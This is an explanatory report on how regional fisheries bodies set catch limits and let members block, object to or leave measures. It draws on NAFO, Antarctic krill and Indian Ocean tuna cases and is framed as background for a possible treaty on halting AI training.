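# Objection and opt-out procedures in regional fisheries organisations, and what they imply for an automatic halt on AI training

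## How regional fisheries bodies set catch limits

A regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO) is a treaty body whose members adopt binding rules for fishing particular stocks or a particular sea area. These rules are called conservation and management measures, or measures for short, and include catch limits, net restrictions and closures of fishing grounds. Many of the treaties let a member opt out of a measure that the others want. In the early 2000s, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reviewed eleven fisheries and whaling bodies and found that most let a member avoid being bound by a measure by objecting to it. States have used these rights for decades. Their experience is relevant to any treaty that would automatically halt the training of advanced AI systems, because such a treaty would have to settle whether a member may refuse the halt.

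### Why these stocks need joint limits

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing in an exclusive economic zone that extends 200 nautical miles from its shore. The high seas begin beyond that line, and Article 87 leaves fishing there open to every state. A straddling stock occurs both in a coastal state's zone and in the high seas next to it. One example is the cod on the Grand Banks of Newfoundland, because parts of the banks extend past Canada's 200-mile limit. Tuna and other highly migratory species pass through the zones of many states and the open ocean between them.

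The UN Secretariat's *Background Paper* (1993), written for a conference on these stocks, explained that open access gives each vessel an incentive to out-fish its competitors, and that the freedom of the high seas reinforces this incentive. Suppose that thirteen equal fleets share a stock, and that taking one tonne above the safe level this year reduces later catches by two tonnes. The fleet that takes the extra tonne keeps all of it but bears only a thirteenth of the loss, about 0.15 tonnes. Every fleet has the same incentive, so all of them overfish, although all would do better if none did.

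When some states limit their catch, the rest are more tempted to fish. A newcomer can take the fish the others leave, and may sell them at a better price. Quota cuts across the North Atlantic and the Barents Sea have helped push the price of cod to a record of more than 9,500 dollars a tonne, according to *Faroese longliners hit by Flemish Cap quota cut*, a report by the Faroese news site Local.fo. A coastal state cannot solve the problem alone, because heavy fishing just outside its zone can undo whatever it does inside.

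Fleets from several countries fished pollock in the central Bering Sea, in a pocket of high seas between the American and Russian zones. The area had no regional commission when the stock declined seriously. China, Japan, South Korea, Poland, Russia and the United States did not agree to suspend fishing until August 1992, and the two-year suspension was voluntary.

### What the law requires

The Convention on the Law of the Sea attaches duties to the freedom to fish on the high seas. Article 116 makes that freedom subject to a state's treaty obligations and to the rights and interests of coastal states. Article 117 requires each state to take conservation measures for its own nationals, or to cooperate with other states in doing so. Under Article 118, states that fish the same stock must negotiate conservation measures and, "as appropriate", set up regional organisations. Under Article 119,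 states setting catch limits must use the best scientific evidence available to them and aim to keep stocks at, or restore them to, levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield (the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year), adjusted for environmental and economic factors. They may not discriminate against the fishermen of any state.

These articles do not assign anyone to set the catch limit. Inside an exclusive economic zone, the coastal state determines the allowable catch, but on the high seas, as the United Nations Secretariat observed, responsibility rests with "States". Article 118 does not expressly require them to keep negotiating until they agree, and it attaches no consequence to failure. The Secretariat argued that a state must still accept reasonable terms, because refusing could breach its duty to conserve under Article 117. The argument is fair, but it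 has practical force only if someone can rule on what is reasonable, and in 1993 the Convention's own procedures for settling disputes had not yet come into effect.

The conference closed in August 1995 with the Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers straddling and highly migratory stocks and entered into force in 2001 (Arctic Portal). Under Article 8(3), where a regional body has the power to adopt measures for a stock, the states that fish the stock on the high seas and the relevant coastal states must either join the body or agree to apply its measures (United Nations, 1995). Under Article 8(4), only states that do one or the other "shall have access to the fishery resources to which those measures apply". Article 17 forbids the remaining states to authorise their vessels to fish for the stock. In exchange, the regional body may not exclude a state that has a "real interest" in the fishery,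 a term the Agreement does not define.

Article 10 requires members of regional fisheries bodies to agree on measures and comply with them. They must also agree on decision-making procedures that "facilitate the adoption of conservation and management measures in a timely and effective ...". The article prescribes no voting rule and does not mention objections, but FAO interpreted this requirement to mean that objection procedures should also be consistent with timely and effective decisions.

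The Agreement leaves two gaps. First, it binds only the states that have joined it, and some members of regional bodies have not. Second, Article 8(4), as worded, opens the fishery to members as well as to states that agree to apply the measures, so a member that refuses a particular measure still qualifies.

### From scientific advice to a total

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) has thirteen members, including Canada, the European Union, Russia and the United States, and regulates fishing beyond national waters off Canada and Greenland. One of its stocks is the cod of the Flemish Cap, an undersea bank east of Newfoundland, which NAFO calls Division 3M. NAFO's report on its 2025 meeting lists this cod separately from the stocks that straddle national waters, so its catch limit is a fairly simple example.

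Under NAFO's *Convention on Cooperation in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries* (2017), the Commission first puts questions to a Scientific Council. Each NAFO member has one representative and one vote on the Commission and may send scientists to the Council. The Council gives its advice by consensus where it can, and otherwise sets out all its members' views. The Commission then adopts a total allowable catch (TAC), the most fish of one stock that all NAFO members together may take in a set period, usually a year.

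The scientists' advice leaves members some choice over the total. *La reunión de la NAFO termina con recortes para 2027*, a September 2026 report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, gives an account of that month's annual meeting from an association of freezer-trawler owners. The association said members had followed the scientists' recommendations but adopted the upper limits of the proposed catches. The total for Flemish Cap cod still fell by 19 per cent, to 12,452 tonnes for 2027.

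Members can also bind themselves in advance. Article 6 of the 1995 United Nations agreement requires states to set reference points for each stock, decide beforehand what they will do if a stock passes them, and then do it "without delay". For Greenland halibut, NAFO uses a harvest control rule, a formula that calculates the next year's catch limit from data on the stock. In September 2026 the rule lowered the limit by about 3 per cent, to 14,351 tonnes, and the Commission adopted that figure, although the trawler owners said the abundance their crews saw at sea justified a considerably higher one.

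### Dividing the total

A total does not tell any one fleet when to stop. For that the members need an allocation, the division of the total into national shares. NAFO set a total of 12,613 tonnes for Flemish Cap cod in 2025; for 2026 NAFO raised it to 15,360 tonnes. The percentages stayed where they were:

| | Share of total | 2025 (tonnes) | 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members and others | 100% | 12,613 | 15,360 |
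| United Kingdom | 9.32% | 1,175.5 | 1,431.6 |
| Norway | 9.25% | 1,166.7 | 1,420.8 |
| Russia | 6.47% | 816.1 | 993.8 |

The cut for 2027 worked the same way. Local.fo reported that the quota for the Faroe Islands, which belong to NAFO through Denmark, falls from 3,433 tonnes to 2,783. Each figure is 22.35 per cent of the total catch limit for its year.

Scientists can estimate how much fishing a stock will bear, but not who deserves the fish. Once the total catch is set, every tonne that one member gains must come from another. Under NAFO's convention, the Commission must take into account the interests of coastal states and of members whose vessels have traditionally fished in the area. For stocks on the Grand Bank and the Flemish Cap, it must also give special consideration to a member whose coastal communities depend mainly on these stocks and which has made extensive efforts to conserve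 them. No formula turns these considerations into percentages. In the early 2000s, FAO found that fisheries bodies generally based shares on historical catches. NAFO's members had already divided the existing stocks among themselves, and a new member could expect a share only in stocks that had not yet been allocated, once these had recovered. The Atlantic tuna commission had agreed on a list of allocation criteria in 2001 but had not ranked them.

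Many disputes are only about how the catch is divided among states. According to the United Nations Secretariat, coastal states in the eastern Pacific left the regional tuna commission's treaty because they considered their quotas unfavourable. The dispute over southern bluefin tuna was about the total catch. Japan sought a higher limit from 1995, but Australia and New Zealand did not agree, so the existing limit stayed in place. Japan later began what it described as experimental fishing. According to FAO, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the three states in 1999 to keep their catches to the last agreed levels.

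A dispute over shares can damage the stock as much as a dispute over the total catch. If one member accepts the total but raises its own share from 5 to 15 per cent, and every member fishes its full share, the catch comes to 110 per cent of what they all agreed was safe.

### Adoption, notice and enforcement

NAFO's members adopt the total and the shares together in a quota table. They generally decide by consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds majority if the chairperson considers that all efforts to reach consensus have failed. The Executive Secretary must send each measure to the members within five working days, and it becomes binding sixty days after it is sent, except on a member that objects in time. NAFO sent out the quota table for 2022 on 5 October 2021 and gave 4 December as the date it would become binding (NAFO 2021). On the same timetable, the limits of September 2026 would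 take effect by about the start of December.

The delay gives members time to object and to change their domestic rules. In the EU, the European Commission tells the Council, where the member states' governments sit, about the new measures and when they are due to enter into force. Other bodies wait longer; FAO found periods of between sixty days and six months. The eastern Pacific tuna commission, which required unanimity and had no objection procedure, could move much faster. Its members could agree in advance that once the commission's Director determined that the catch had reached a certain level, he would give notice and the fishery would close two weeks later.

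The flag state, the state whose flag a vessel flies, must then carry out the limit. NAFO's convention obliges each member to ensure that its vessels comply, to keep them out of the area unless it has authorised them, to investigate alleged infringements and to impose penalties that deprive offenders of their gains. A flag state does much of this through licences. The UK government's *Licence to Fish in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization Regulatory Area* for cod in 2026 requires the master of a vessel to report the catch on board electronically at least six hours before entry. Inspectors from other members may board a ship, but they send the evidence to the flag state, which prosecutes. The United Nations agreement of 1995 gives the flag state three working days to respond to the inspectors' report, and it may then investigate the matter itself or authorise the inspecting state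 to do so. If it does neither and the violation looks serious, the inspectors may stay on board and, where appropriate, have the ship brought to port.

### Consent and the ways out

No one in this process has authority over the member states. As the United Nations Secretariat put it, states have given fisheries commissions no supranational functions, and FAO counted some governments' reluctance to delegate decision-making power among the main constraints on these bodies. Under the principle of consent, a treaty rule binds a state only if the state has accepted it, either directly or by joining a treaty that lets others decide within agreed limits.

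The Secretariat thought that the general duties in the Law of the Sea Convention qualified this principle. It argued that if the states cooperating over a high-seas stock conclude that conserving it requires a moratorium, other states must observe the moratorium too, unless they can show that Article 119 does not justify it. A complete stop would then be harder to escape than the principle of consent alone suggests. But this was a legal opinion, not a judgment, and a state that disagreed would keep fishing until a court or its own government stopped it.

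A member can lawfully avoid a catch limit in three ways. It can block the limit before adoption if the body decides by consensus or unanimity. It can object after adoption, if the treaty allows objections, and remain a member. It can also leave the body.

States have rarely chosen to leave NAFO. It lists ten former members, but eight lost their seats because they joined the European Union or ceased to exist as states. Romania withdrew at the end of 2002 and Bulgaria at the end of 2006, the day before it entered the EU. A state that leaves gives up its vote. If it has joined the Fish Stocks Agreement, Article 8(4) also bars it from the fishery unless it agrees to apply NAFO's measures.

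## Consensus: blocking a limit before it is adopted

When a body decides by consensus, one member can stop the others from adopting a catch limit. That member keeps its vote and its access to the fishery, unlike a state that leaves the body.

### What consensus means

A body decides by consensus when no member formally objects at the time of the decision. A delegation with doubts about a measure can stay silent and let it pass, and a delegation that misses the meeting cannot block it.

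Strict unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, so a single abstention defeats a proposal. A formal veto is a treaty right that allows particular members to defeat a decision that otherwise has enough votes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have one under the UN Charter. Consensus in effect gives every member the power to block a decision, which no single member has under majority voting. In fisheries bodies the majority required is usually two-thirds or three-quarters.

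The legal scholar Schatz (2024), in *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures*, counted sixteen bodies within the scope of the Fish Stocks Agreement. Eight require consensus and eight allow majority decisions:

| Consensus required | Majority decision possible |
|---|---|
| Antarctic marine living resources | Atlantic tunas (two-thirds) |
| Central Arctic Ocean | Indian Ocean tuna (two-thirds) |
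| Central Bering Sea pollock | Mediterranean (two-thirds) |
| Eastern Pacific tuna | North-East Atlantic (two-thirds) |
| Joint Norwegian-Russian commission | North Pacific (two-thirds) |
| South East Atlantic | Northwest Atlantic (two-thirds) |
| Southern bluefin tuna | South Pacific (three-quarters) |
| Southern Indian Ocean | Western and Central Pacific (three-quarters, with exceptions) |

Nine of the sixteen bodies need consensus to set a catch limit, so a single member can block the limit. One of the nine is the Western and Central Pacific commission, which can vote on most matters but needs consensus for total allowable catches and their allocation.

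The possibility of a vote matters even when nobody calls one. A lone opponent in NAFO knows that the others can outvote it if talks fail, a risk it would not face in the Antarctic commission.

### Whether consensus produces weak limits

According to Schatz, many scholars and many of the panels that review the performance of fisheries bodies argue that consensus weakens every measure to what the most reluctant member will accept. Some of them also call consensus undemocratic because one member can preserve the status quo.

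Consensus favours the most reluctant member, but how far depends on how much that member fears a failure to agree. Suppose that five members want annual catches of 10,000, 12,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tonnes, and that each accepts any limit closer to its own figure than the catch that would result without agreement. If the fleets would otherwise take 40,000 tonnes, the member that wants 30,000 accepts any limit above 20,000. If an old limit of 32,000 tonnes would otherwise stay in force, the same member accepts nothing below 28,000. Under a rule requiring four votes out of five, even a limit of 12,000 tonnes would pass in either case.

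Defenders of consensus reply that members are more likely to accept a rule, and so obey it, if none of them opposed it. A case from the Indian Ocean gives this reply some support. In February 2023, the tuna commission there voted 16 to 7, with one abstention, to restrict drifting fish-aggregating devices, which are floating objects that attract tuna. Eleven members then lodged objections, which was enough to cancel the measure for everyone.

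Schatz warns that no in-depth empirical study has linked voting rules to how well these bodies manage fish, so neither side can claim proof. Good compliance would be weak evidence anyway, since members can easily obey a limit that doesn't restrict their fishing. The Antarctic krill fishery offers a fairer test, because every member accepted a limit there that later became restrictive.

The effect of a consensus rule also depends on who the members are. The Norwegian-Russian commission has two parties, so a majority vote would still require both to agree. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has 27 members, including fishing nations and states that mainly want protected areas. In 2025 the European Union offered to pay for an outside review of the commission's performance. CCAMLR recorded that the proposal failed and that the EU blamed one member's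 opposition.

### What happens if nobody agrees

When members fail to agree, the existing rules determine whether a restriction lapses or stays in force. Some measures expire unless members renew them, so a state that blocks renewal frees its own fleet along with everyone else's. Other measures stand until members change them, so a state that blocks a change keeps the old limit in force. This suits the state if it fears a higher catch or if the limit is already loose.

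#### Tropical tuna in the eastern Pacific

In 2020, the members of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) came within nine days of losing their main rules. These rules covered bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack tuna, included a 72-day closure, and were due to expire on 31 December. The commission's scientists wanted to keep them for 2021 and add limits on fishing around floating objects, because they believed this kind of fishing had increased fishing mortality.

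The members met by video from 30 November to 4 December and rejected every version. According to IATTC's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2020) for that session, some delegations opposed new rules on fish-aggregating devices. Colombia, which wanted such rules, cut its proposal from three years to one, then reduced it to an extension with some added definitions and data requirements. One delegation still refused. The United States proposed a plain extension, but Colombia and others turned it down because it would have given the opponents of new rules everything they wanted.

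Delegations on both sides had blocked proposals, although Chase (2020), in the press report *IATTC leaves tropical tuna unmanaged as meeting fails to reach consensus*, named Colombia as the sole opponent. The members met again on 22 December and extended the measure for a year by consensus, according to IATTC's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2020) for the second session. The measure therefore never lapsed, though Chase had written that the fishery would have no rules from 1 January. Most of the Central American states in a regional fisheries organisation had already planned to apply the old rules voluntarily if the talks failed.

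The terms of the extension show that Colombia's side had the weaker bargaining position. In IATTC's *Resolution on Conservation and Management Measures for Tropical Tunas in 2021* (2020), the members kept the existing rules and promised an extraordinary meeting on additional ones by June 2021. Colombia's side obtained further talks but no new limits on the devices. Its threat to let the measure expire was hard to believe because it wanted stricter management, and a lapse would have meant looser management. States that would have welcomed fewer rules had less to fear from the deadline.

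The neighbouring Western and Central Pacific commission faced a similar deadline, as its own tropical tuna measure was due to expire in February 2021. Its members agreed to continue the measure, according to SeafoodSource's *WCPFC secures consensus to continue tropical tuna measure*.

#### Antarctic krill

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. In the Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean, which the Antarctic commission calls Area 48, two measures governed the krill fishery until 2024. Measure 51-01 caps the catch at 620,000 tonnes a season and remains in force until members change it. Measure 51-07 divided that amount among four subareas so that the fleet could not take it all in one place, and it had an expiry date.

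The cap is called a trigger level because it was first meant to trigger further limits. In 1991 the members set a limit of 1.5 million tonnes for the area. They agreed that they would need to set limits on a finer scale if catches in three of the subareas passed 620,000 tonnes in a season, according to CCAMLR's report on the stock. In 2000 they agreed that catches should not exceed a trigger level. The precautionary limit has since risen to 5.61 million tonnes, but the fleet may take only about 11 per cent of it until the members agree on more detailed rules.

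In 2024 most members wanted a package that would raise krill limits only alongside a marine protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula, which Argentina and Chile had proposed. China wanted to proceed with the krill rules without waiting for the protected area, and Russia rejected the scientific and legal case for linking the two. When the package failed, the chairman proposed extending measure 51-07 for one season.

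That failed as well, and the measure expired. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-third meeting of the Commission* (2024), Russia noted that 51-07 set no catch limit of its own. China considered the trigger level precautionary by itself and called the expiry "a natural outcome of its text". Most members replied that without 51-07, vessels could take the entire 620,000 tonnes from any one subarea. The official record states only that there was no consensus, but *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) states that China and Russia blocked the renewal and that this made it much easier for krill fishers to increase their individual catches.

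In 2024/25, the first season after the measure expired, the fleet took about 58 per cent of its catch, roughly 360,000 tonnes, from Subarea 48.1 around the Antarctic Peninsula. That was more than double the amount taken there the season before, and the expired measure had allowed 155,000 tonnes. The commission's Scientific Committee concluded that such catches could not have occurred under 51-07, although it thought that sea ice and the patchy distribution of krill may also have influenced where vessels fished. Chile's delegation told CCAMLR that its vessels left the subarea voluntarily once the old limit was reached.

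The standing measure still closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, after catches reached the trigger level for the first time. The season should have lasted until December, according to PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*. The final catch exceeded the trigger by 4,917 tonnes, or 0.8 per cent.

The closure supports the argument for consensus. The members had accepted the cap long before, and their fleets stopped when it took effect, even though they lost months of fishing. But they had accepted the cap when it hardly restricted them. As late as 2009, the catch was only 125,826 tonnes. It would probably have been much harder to get the same 27 members to agree on a new cap of 620,000 tonnes in July 2025, when the fleet was about to reach it.

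At the 2025 meeting, Norway proposed raising the cap to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, and the EU and others wanted a new measure to spread the catch. Members blocked both proposals, as reported in Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Chile had said openly that it would not support any increase unless the commission also fully implemented the protected area.

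The fleet reached the cap again in 2026, and the season ended on 12 August, according to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026). The members met in Hobart from 19 to 30 October and again adopted neither a higher cap nor the protected area, which China and Russia opposed, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. They also did not agree on how to divide the 620,000 tonnes among the subareas, as Russia's fisheries research institute confirmed in Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*. In the 2026/27 season vessels may therefore compete for krill anywhere in the four subareas until they reach the cap. Some members will keep negotiating over the protected area between meetings, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

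Each side gets half of what it wants by doing nothing. States that oppose a larger catch rely on the cap, which continues without anyone's consent, while those that oppose spreading the catch rely on the expiry of 51-07, which nobody can reverse without their consent. The second group's gain is limited, though, because vessels that crowd into the best grounds use up the shared total sooner.

#### When the default is itself in dispute

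Members do not always agree on what the absence of a measure means. The Antarctic commission (CCAMLR) failed to adopt its usual measure for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia (Subarea 48.3) for three seasons, starting with 2021/22. Vessels still fished there without one in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to CCAMLR's 2024 report. Yet Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*, a Russian account of the 2026 meeting, describes the fishery as closed since 2023. At that meeting, a British proposal for catch limits in 2026/27 again failed to reach consensus.

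A state that blocks a measure stops the fishing if the fishery is closed by default, but if it is open by default, the state removes the catch limit and leaves its rivals free to fish. Unless the treaty specifies the default in advance, each government can choose the reading that suits it.

### Reverse consensus

The 1994 Dispute Settlement Understanding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) keeps consensus but removes a single member's power to block. It applies reverse consensus, under which a decision takes effect unless every member present agrees to stop it.

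A WTO dispute begins when one member complains that another has broken trade rules. A panel of independent experts hears the case and writes a report, which goes to a body on which all members sit. That body must adopt the report within sixty days of its circulation unless one of the parties appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it. The winning state would have to join that consensus and has no reason to, so adoption is practically automatic. The same rule applies to setting up a panel, adopting the ruling on an appeal and authorising retaliation. Under the earlier trade treaty, adoption itself required consensus, so the losing state could block the ruling against it.

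None of the sixteen bodies in Schatz's tables decides on measures this way. Under this rule, krill measure 51-07 would have stayed in force in 2024 unless all 27 members had agreed to drop it, so a refusal by China or Russia would not have ended it. The rule could also entrench a bad measure. If a catch limit turned out to be far too high, one state that profited from it could keep it in force.

Reverse consensus shifts power to whoever writes the proposal. In trade disputes, an independent panel writes it. In a fisheries body, the scientific committee would be the natural author, but member states send the scientists, and NAFO's Scientific Council seeks consensus on its advice. A state that could no longer block the limit would have good reason to fight over the advice instead.

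The WTO's automatic adoption of rulings had another weakness, because one member could disable it by blocking an earlier step that still needed everyone's consent. Members appoint the judges of the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear appeals. A state that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from being adopted by filing an appeal that cannot be heard, although the rule on automatic adoption remains in place.

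Existing fisheries bodies would also struggle to introduce such a rule, because their voting procedures are part of their founding treaties, which FAO found difficult to amend.

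## Objection: refusing a limit after it is adopted

An objection is a formal notice that exempts a member from a measure if the member lodges it within a set time after adoption. Unlike a refusal under consensus, an objection does not stop the other members from adopting a limit. If twelve members of a fisheries body vote for a lower catch and the thirteenth objects, only the twelve must fish less.

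Nine of the sixteen bodies that Schatz compared allow objections. Seven of the nine can adopt measures by majority vote, where the right to object mainly protects members that lose the vote. Governments wrote this right into the treaties partly to persuade fishing states to join. The other two, the Antarctic and South East Atlantic commissions, decide by consensus. A member of either might object because it missed the meeting, or because its government later concludes that it cannot carry out the measure or that its delegates exceeded their instructions.

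According to FAO, objections can weaken or delay measures, but they may also prevent complete deadlock among members.

### The procedure

Any member may object, even one that voted for the measure or has lost its right to vote. Yemen was behind on its contributions to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) when it objected to a measure in 2023, and the secretariat still treated the objection as valid. Cooperating non-members, which agree to apply a body's measures without joining its treaty, cannot object. Schatz considers this unfair because these states have less freedom than full members to refuse a measure, even though they have promised less.

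The time limit runs from the day the secretariat notifies members of the measure. Once one member objects, the others get extra time:

| Body | Time to object | Extra time after a first objection |
|---|---|---|
| North-East Atlantic | 50 days | 40 days |
| Northwest Atlantic (NAFO) | 60 days | 20 days |
| Indian Ocean tuna | 120 days | 60 days |
| Mediterranean | 120 days | 60 days |
| Atlantic tunas | Six months | 60 days |

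Some treaties extend the objection period again if another objection arrives during the extra time. The remaining members then have at least fifteen days from the notice of that objection in NAFO, and at least forty-five days in the Atlantic tuna commission. An objection that arrives after the deadline has no legal effect.

The measure binds no member during the extra time, so a single objection delays it even for members that support it. When the extra time ends, the measure takes effect for all members except those that objected.

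A member can withdraw its objection at any time. If the measure is already in force, it then binds the member immediately, unless the treaty lets the member name a later date. On 13 March 2023, the IOTC circulated Somalia's objection to the measure that Yemen also opposed, and on 25 March it circulated Somalia's withdrawal (IOTC, 2023).

NAFO and the North-East Atlantic commission also let members leave a measure after the objection deadline has passed. In NAFO, once a measure has been in force for a year, a member can give notice that it no longer intends to comply, and the measure stops binding that member a year after the notice arrives. Any other member can then leave the same measure immediately by giving notice. The objection deadline therefore offers less certainty than it seems to, since a member that misses it can still leave about two years after the measure takes effect.

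### How one objection leads to others

The extra time exists to keep competition fair. Members that accepted a limit assuming their rivals would follow it can reconsider when a rival drops out. But it also encourages more members to drop out.

Each objection to a catch limit gives the remaining members a stronger reason to object. Suppose ten members each catch 10,000 tonnes a year, and a new measure lowers the total from 100,000 tonnes to 80,000, or 8,000 each. If one member objects and keeps catching 10,000, the other nine must cut to about 7,780 tonnes each to hold the total at 80,000. After three objections, the remaining seven must cut to about 7,140 each, and after five, the remaining five must cut to 6,000. If the remaining members stay at 8,000 instead, the total rises above 80,000, and they have reduced their catch without getting the recovery they were promised.

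If fewer than a quarter of the Atlantic tuna commission's members object to a limit, the commission tells the objectors that it considers their objections to have no effect, and each then has sixty days to reaffirm. With the 52 members that Schatz counted, this rule applies to any group of up to twelve objectors. A government determined to stay out needs only to send a second letter. But a government that objected mainly because it expected many others to do so learns that few did, and can let its objection lapse.

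### Reservation, breach and withdrawal

An objection differs in legal effect from a reservation and from other ways of escaping a treaty rule. A state makes a reservation to exclude or change the effect of a treaty provision, and must do so when it signs or joins the treaty, before it knows what limits the treaty body will adopt. A state that objects already knows the catch limit, and refuses only that decision. Article 42 of the Fish Stocks Agreement prohibits reservations, but Schatz notes that international fisheries law does not explicitly prohibit objection procedures.

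A member commits a breach if it exceeds a limit that binds it. Under the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's *Resolution 26/01 On establishing interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna*, adopted in May 2026, a member that exceeds its limit in 2027 loses the same tonnage from its limit for 2029. If it exceeds its limit two years running, it loses 125 per cent of the excess. A member that has objected can catch the same amount without any deduction under the resolution.

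A state that objects to a limit keeps its vote and can even use it on the rules that its competitors must follow. It would lose that vote if it withdrew from the treaty, as Eritrea did when it left the Indian Ocean commission at the end of 2023.

### Duties that survive an objection

A valid objection frees a state from one measure, but not from the Law of the Sea Convention or, if the state has joined it, the Fish Stocks Agreement. The objector must still cooperate in conserving the stock and apply the precautionary approach, which Article 6 of the Agreement describes as being more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate. An objector could therefore comply with its regional treaty and still break the Agreement.

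These duties limit how a state may use its freedom, but not precisely. A state that refuses a cut from 10,000 tonnes to 8,000 because it considers the division unfair, and then limits its own fleet to 8,500, could defend itself fairly easily. If it raised its catch to 20,000 tonnes while scientists warned that the stock was shrinking, it would probably be in breach. The Agreement sets no numerical threshold between these cases, and another state would have to persuade a court or tribunal that the catch was a breach.

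Lodge and colleagues argued in 2007 that a member which refuses a measure should not have access to the fish it covers, just as a non-member would not. Their argument fits the purpose of the Agreement, but the wording of Article 8(4) allows any member access, so they relied on the spirit of the article. *The misuse of objections and the impact on sustainable fisheries management* (2023), by the Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF, repeats the argument in a campaign to abolish the Indian Ocean objection procedure.

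Other members can also make an objector's fishing harder. In 2026 Russia raised its mackerel quota in the North-East Atlantic to 67,548 tonnes. The other members of the regional commission agreed to limit Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. They also agreed not to refuel Russian vessels that exceed the limit, and not to take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland planned to close their ports to those vessels. According to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026), the European Commission expected the measures to take effect on 28 August despite Russia's objection. If Russia lodged that objection formally under the commission's treaty, the limit does not bind Russia. The other members can still enforce the bans on refuelling and landing, because these apply to their own ports and companies.

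### How the bodies differ

Newer and reformed treaties attach conditions to the right. They may require an objector to give reasons, often from a closed list, such as that the measure is unlawful or discriminates against it. Some also require an equivalent alternative measure, a rule that the objector must adopt for itself and that has the same effect as the measure it refuses. A few provide for outsiders to examine the case. The table follows Schatz's comparison:

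| Body | Decision rule | Reasons required | Alternative measure required | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic tunas | Two-thirds | No | No | None |
| Indian Ocean tuna | Two-thirds | No | No | None |
| North-East Atlantic | Two-thirds | No | No | None |
| Antarctic | Consensus | No | No | None |
| Mediterranean | Two-thirds | Yes | No | None |
| South East Atlantic | Consensus | Yes | Suggested | Optional expert panel |
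| Northwest Atlantic | Two-thirds | Yes | Yes | Optional panel, not binding |
| North Pacific | Two-thirds (disputed) | Yes | Yes | Commission, with outside experts |
| South Pacific | Three-quarters | Yes | Yes | Automatic panel |
| Western and Central Pacific | Three-quarters; consensus for catch limits | Review only, on set grounds | Not applicable | Panel |

For the North Pacific, the Global Tuna Alliance and its partners give a three-quarters majority instead of two-thirds.

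The review column matters most. Schatz considers the requirements to give reasons and propose an alternative measure little more than a legal formality where nobody judges them, although they may have political effects. For example, a Mediterranean objector must give reasons, but no panel can find them inadequate.

Members of the North-East Atlantic commission agreed in 2004 to require objecting members to give reasons and propose alternative measures, and members of the Atlantic tuna commission did so in 2019. Neither amendment had entered into force by June 2024, when Schatz published his comparison, so the table shows the older rules. The Atlantic tuna amendment would keep the right to object. Reform is slow because an amendment needs the approval of governments that may want to use the old clause. Governments still included an objection procedure in the UN agreement on biodiversity in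 the high seas, which they adopted in 2023.

The Western and Central Pacific commission replaced objections with a right to a review. A member that voted against a measure, or was absent, has thirty days to ask for a panel. It must argue that the decision conflicts with the commission's convention, the Fish Stocks Agreement or the Law of the Sea Convention, or that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it. If the panel finds no need for a change, the measure binds every member thirty days later, including the one that complained. If the panel recommends a change, the commission must amend the measure to match or revoke it. The drawback is that one complaint keeps the measure from binding anyone while the panel works.

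In the eastern Pacific tuna commission, a member that missed a meeting can cancel certain decisions for all members by replying within thirty days that it cannot join the consensus.

### Three sets of rules for one stock

A member that objects to a new rule often remains bound by an older one. The Indian Ocean commission calls its measures resolutions and numbers them by year, so 21/01 is the first resolution of 2021. FAO's Legal Office advised the commission that each resolution is independent of the others, so a member that objects to a new resolution is still bound by the one it replaces.

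The yellowfin tuna rules show where this can lead. The commission adopted a rebuilding plan in 2018, replaced it in 2019 and replaced it again in 2021. India objected to both replacements. Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia accepted the plan of 2019 but objected to that of 2021. IOTC (2026) set out the result in a list that its secretariat prepared for the members' annual meeting:

| Yellowfin plan | Members it binds |
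|---|---|
| Resolution 18/01 | India |
| Resolution 19/01 | Iran, Madagascar, Oman, Somalia |
| Resolution 21/01 | All other members |

IOTC's *Interpretation of Resolution 25/03* (2026) records that the 2021 plan took effect on 17 December 2021. From then on, three sets of catch rules applied to the same fish. The commission had to establish which plan applied to a member before it could judge whether that member had overfished.

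India and Somalia both objected to a 2025 resolution on sharks that replaced five older ones. Four of the five still bind both countries. The fifth binds only Somalia, because India objected to it in 2013.

The older rule is often weaker, but it may still bind the objector. Pakistan objected to a 2017 ban on large driftnets but remains subject to the 2012 ban. In other cases the secretariat lists no older rule that still applies. For the 2025 skipjack limits, it records only that they do not bind India, Somalia and South Korea.

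It is hard to tell how much the yellowfin objections harmed the stock. Six countries that had objected or were expected to object in 2021 caught 170,179 tonnes in 2019. The Global Tuna Alliance estimated that if they all kept fishing at that level, the total catch in 2022 could reach 465,214 tonnes, 64,203 above the agreed limit (SeafoodSource, *Concerns emerge that IOTC yellowfin tuna agreement could flop*). In 2023 the alliance and its partners gave a lower figure of about 440,000 tonnes and expected the stock to shrink further.

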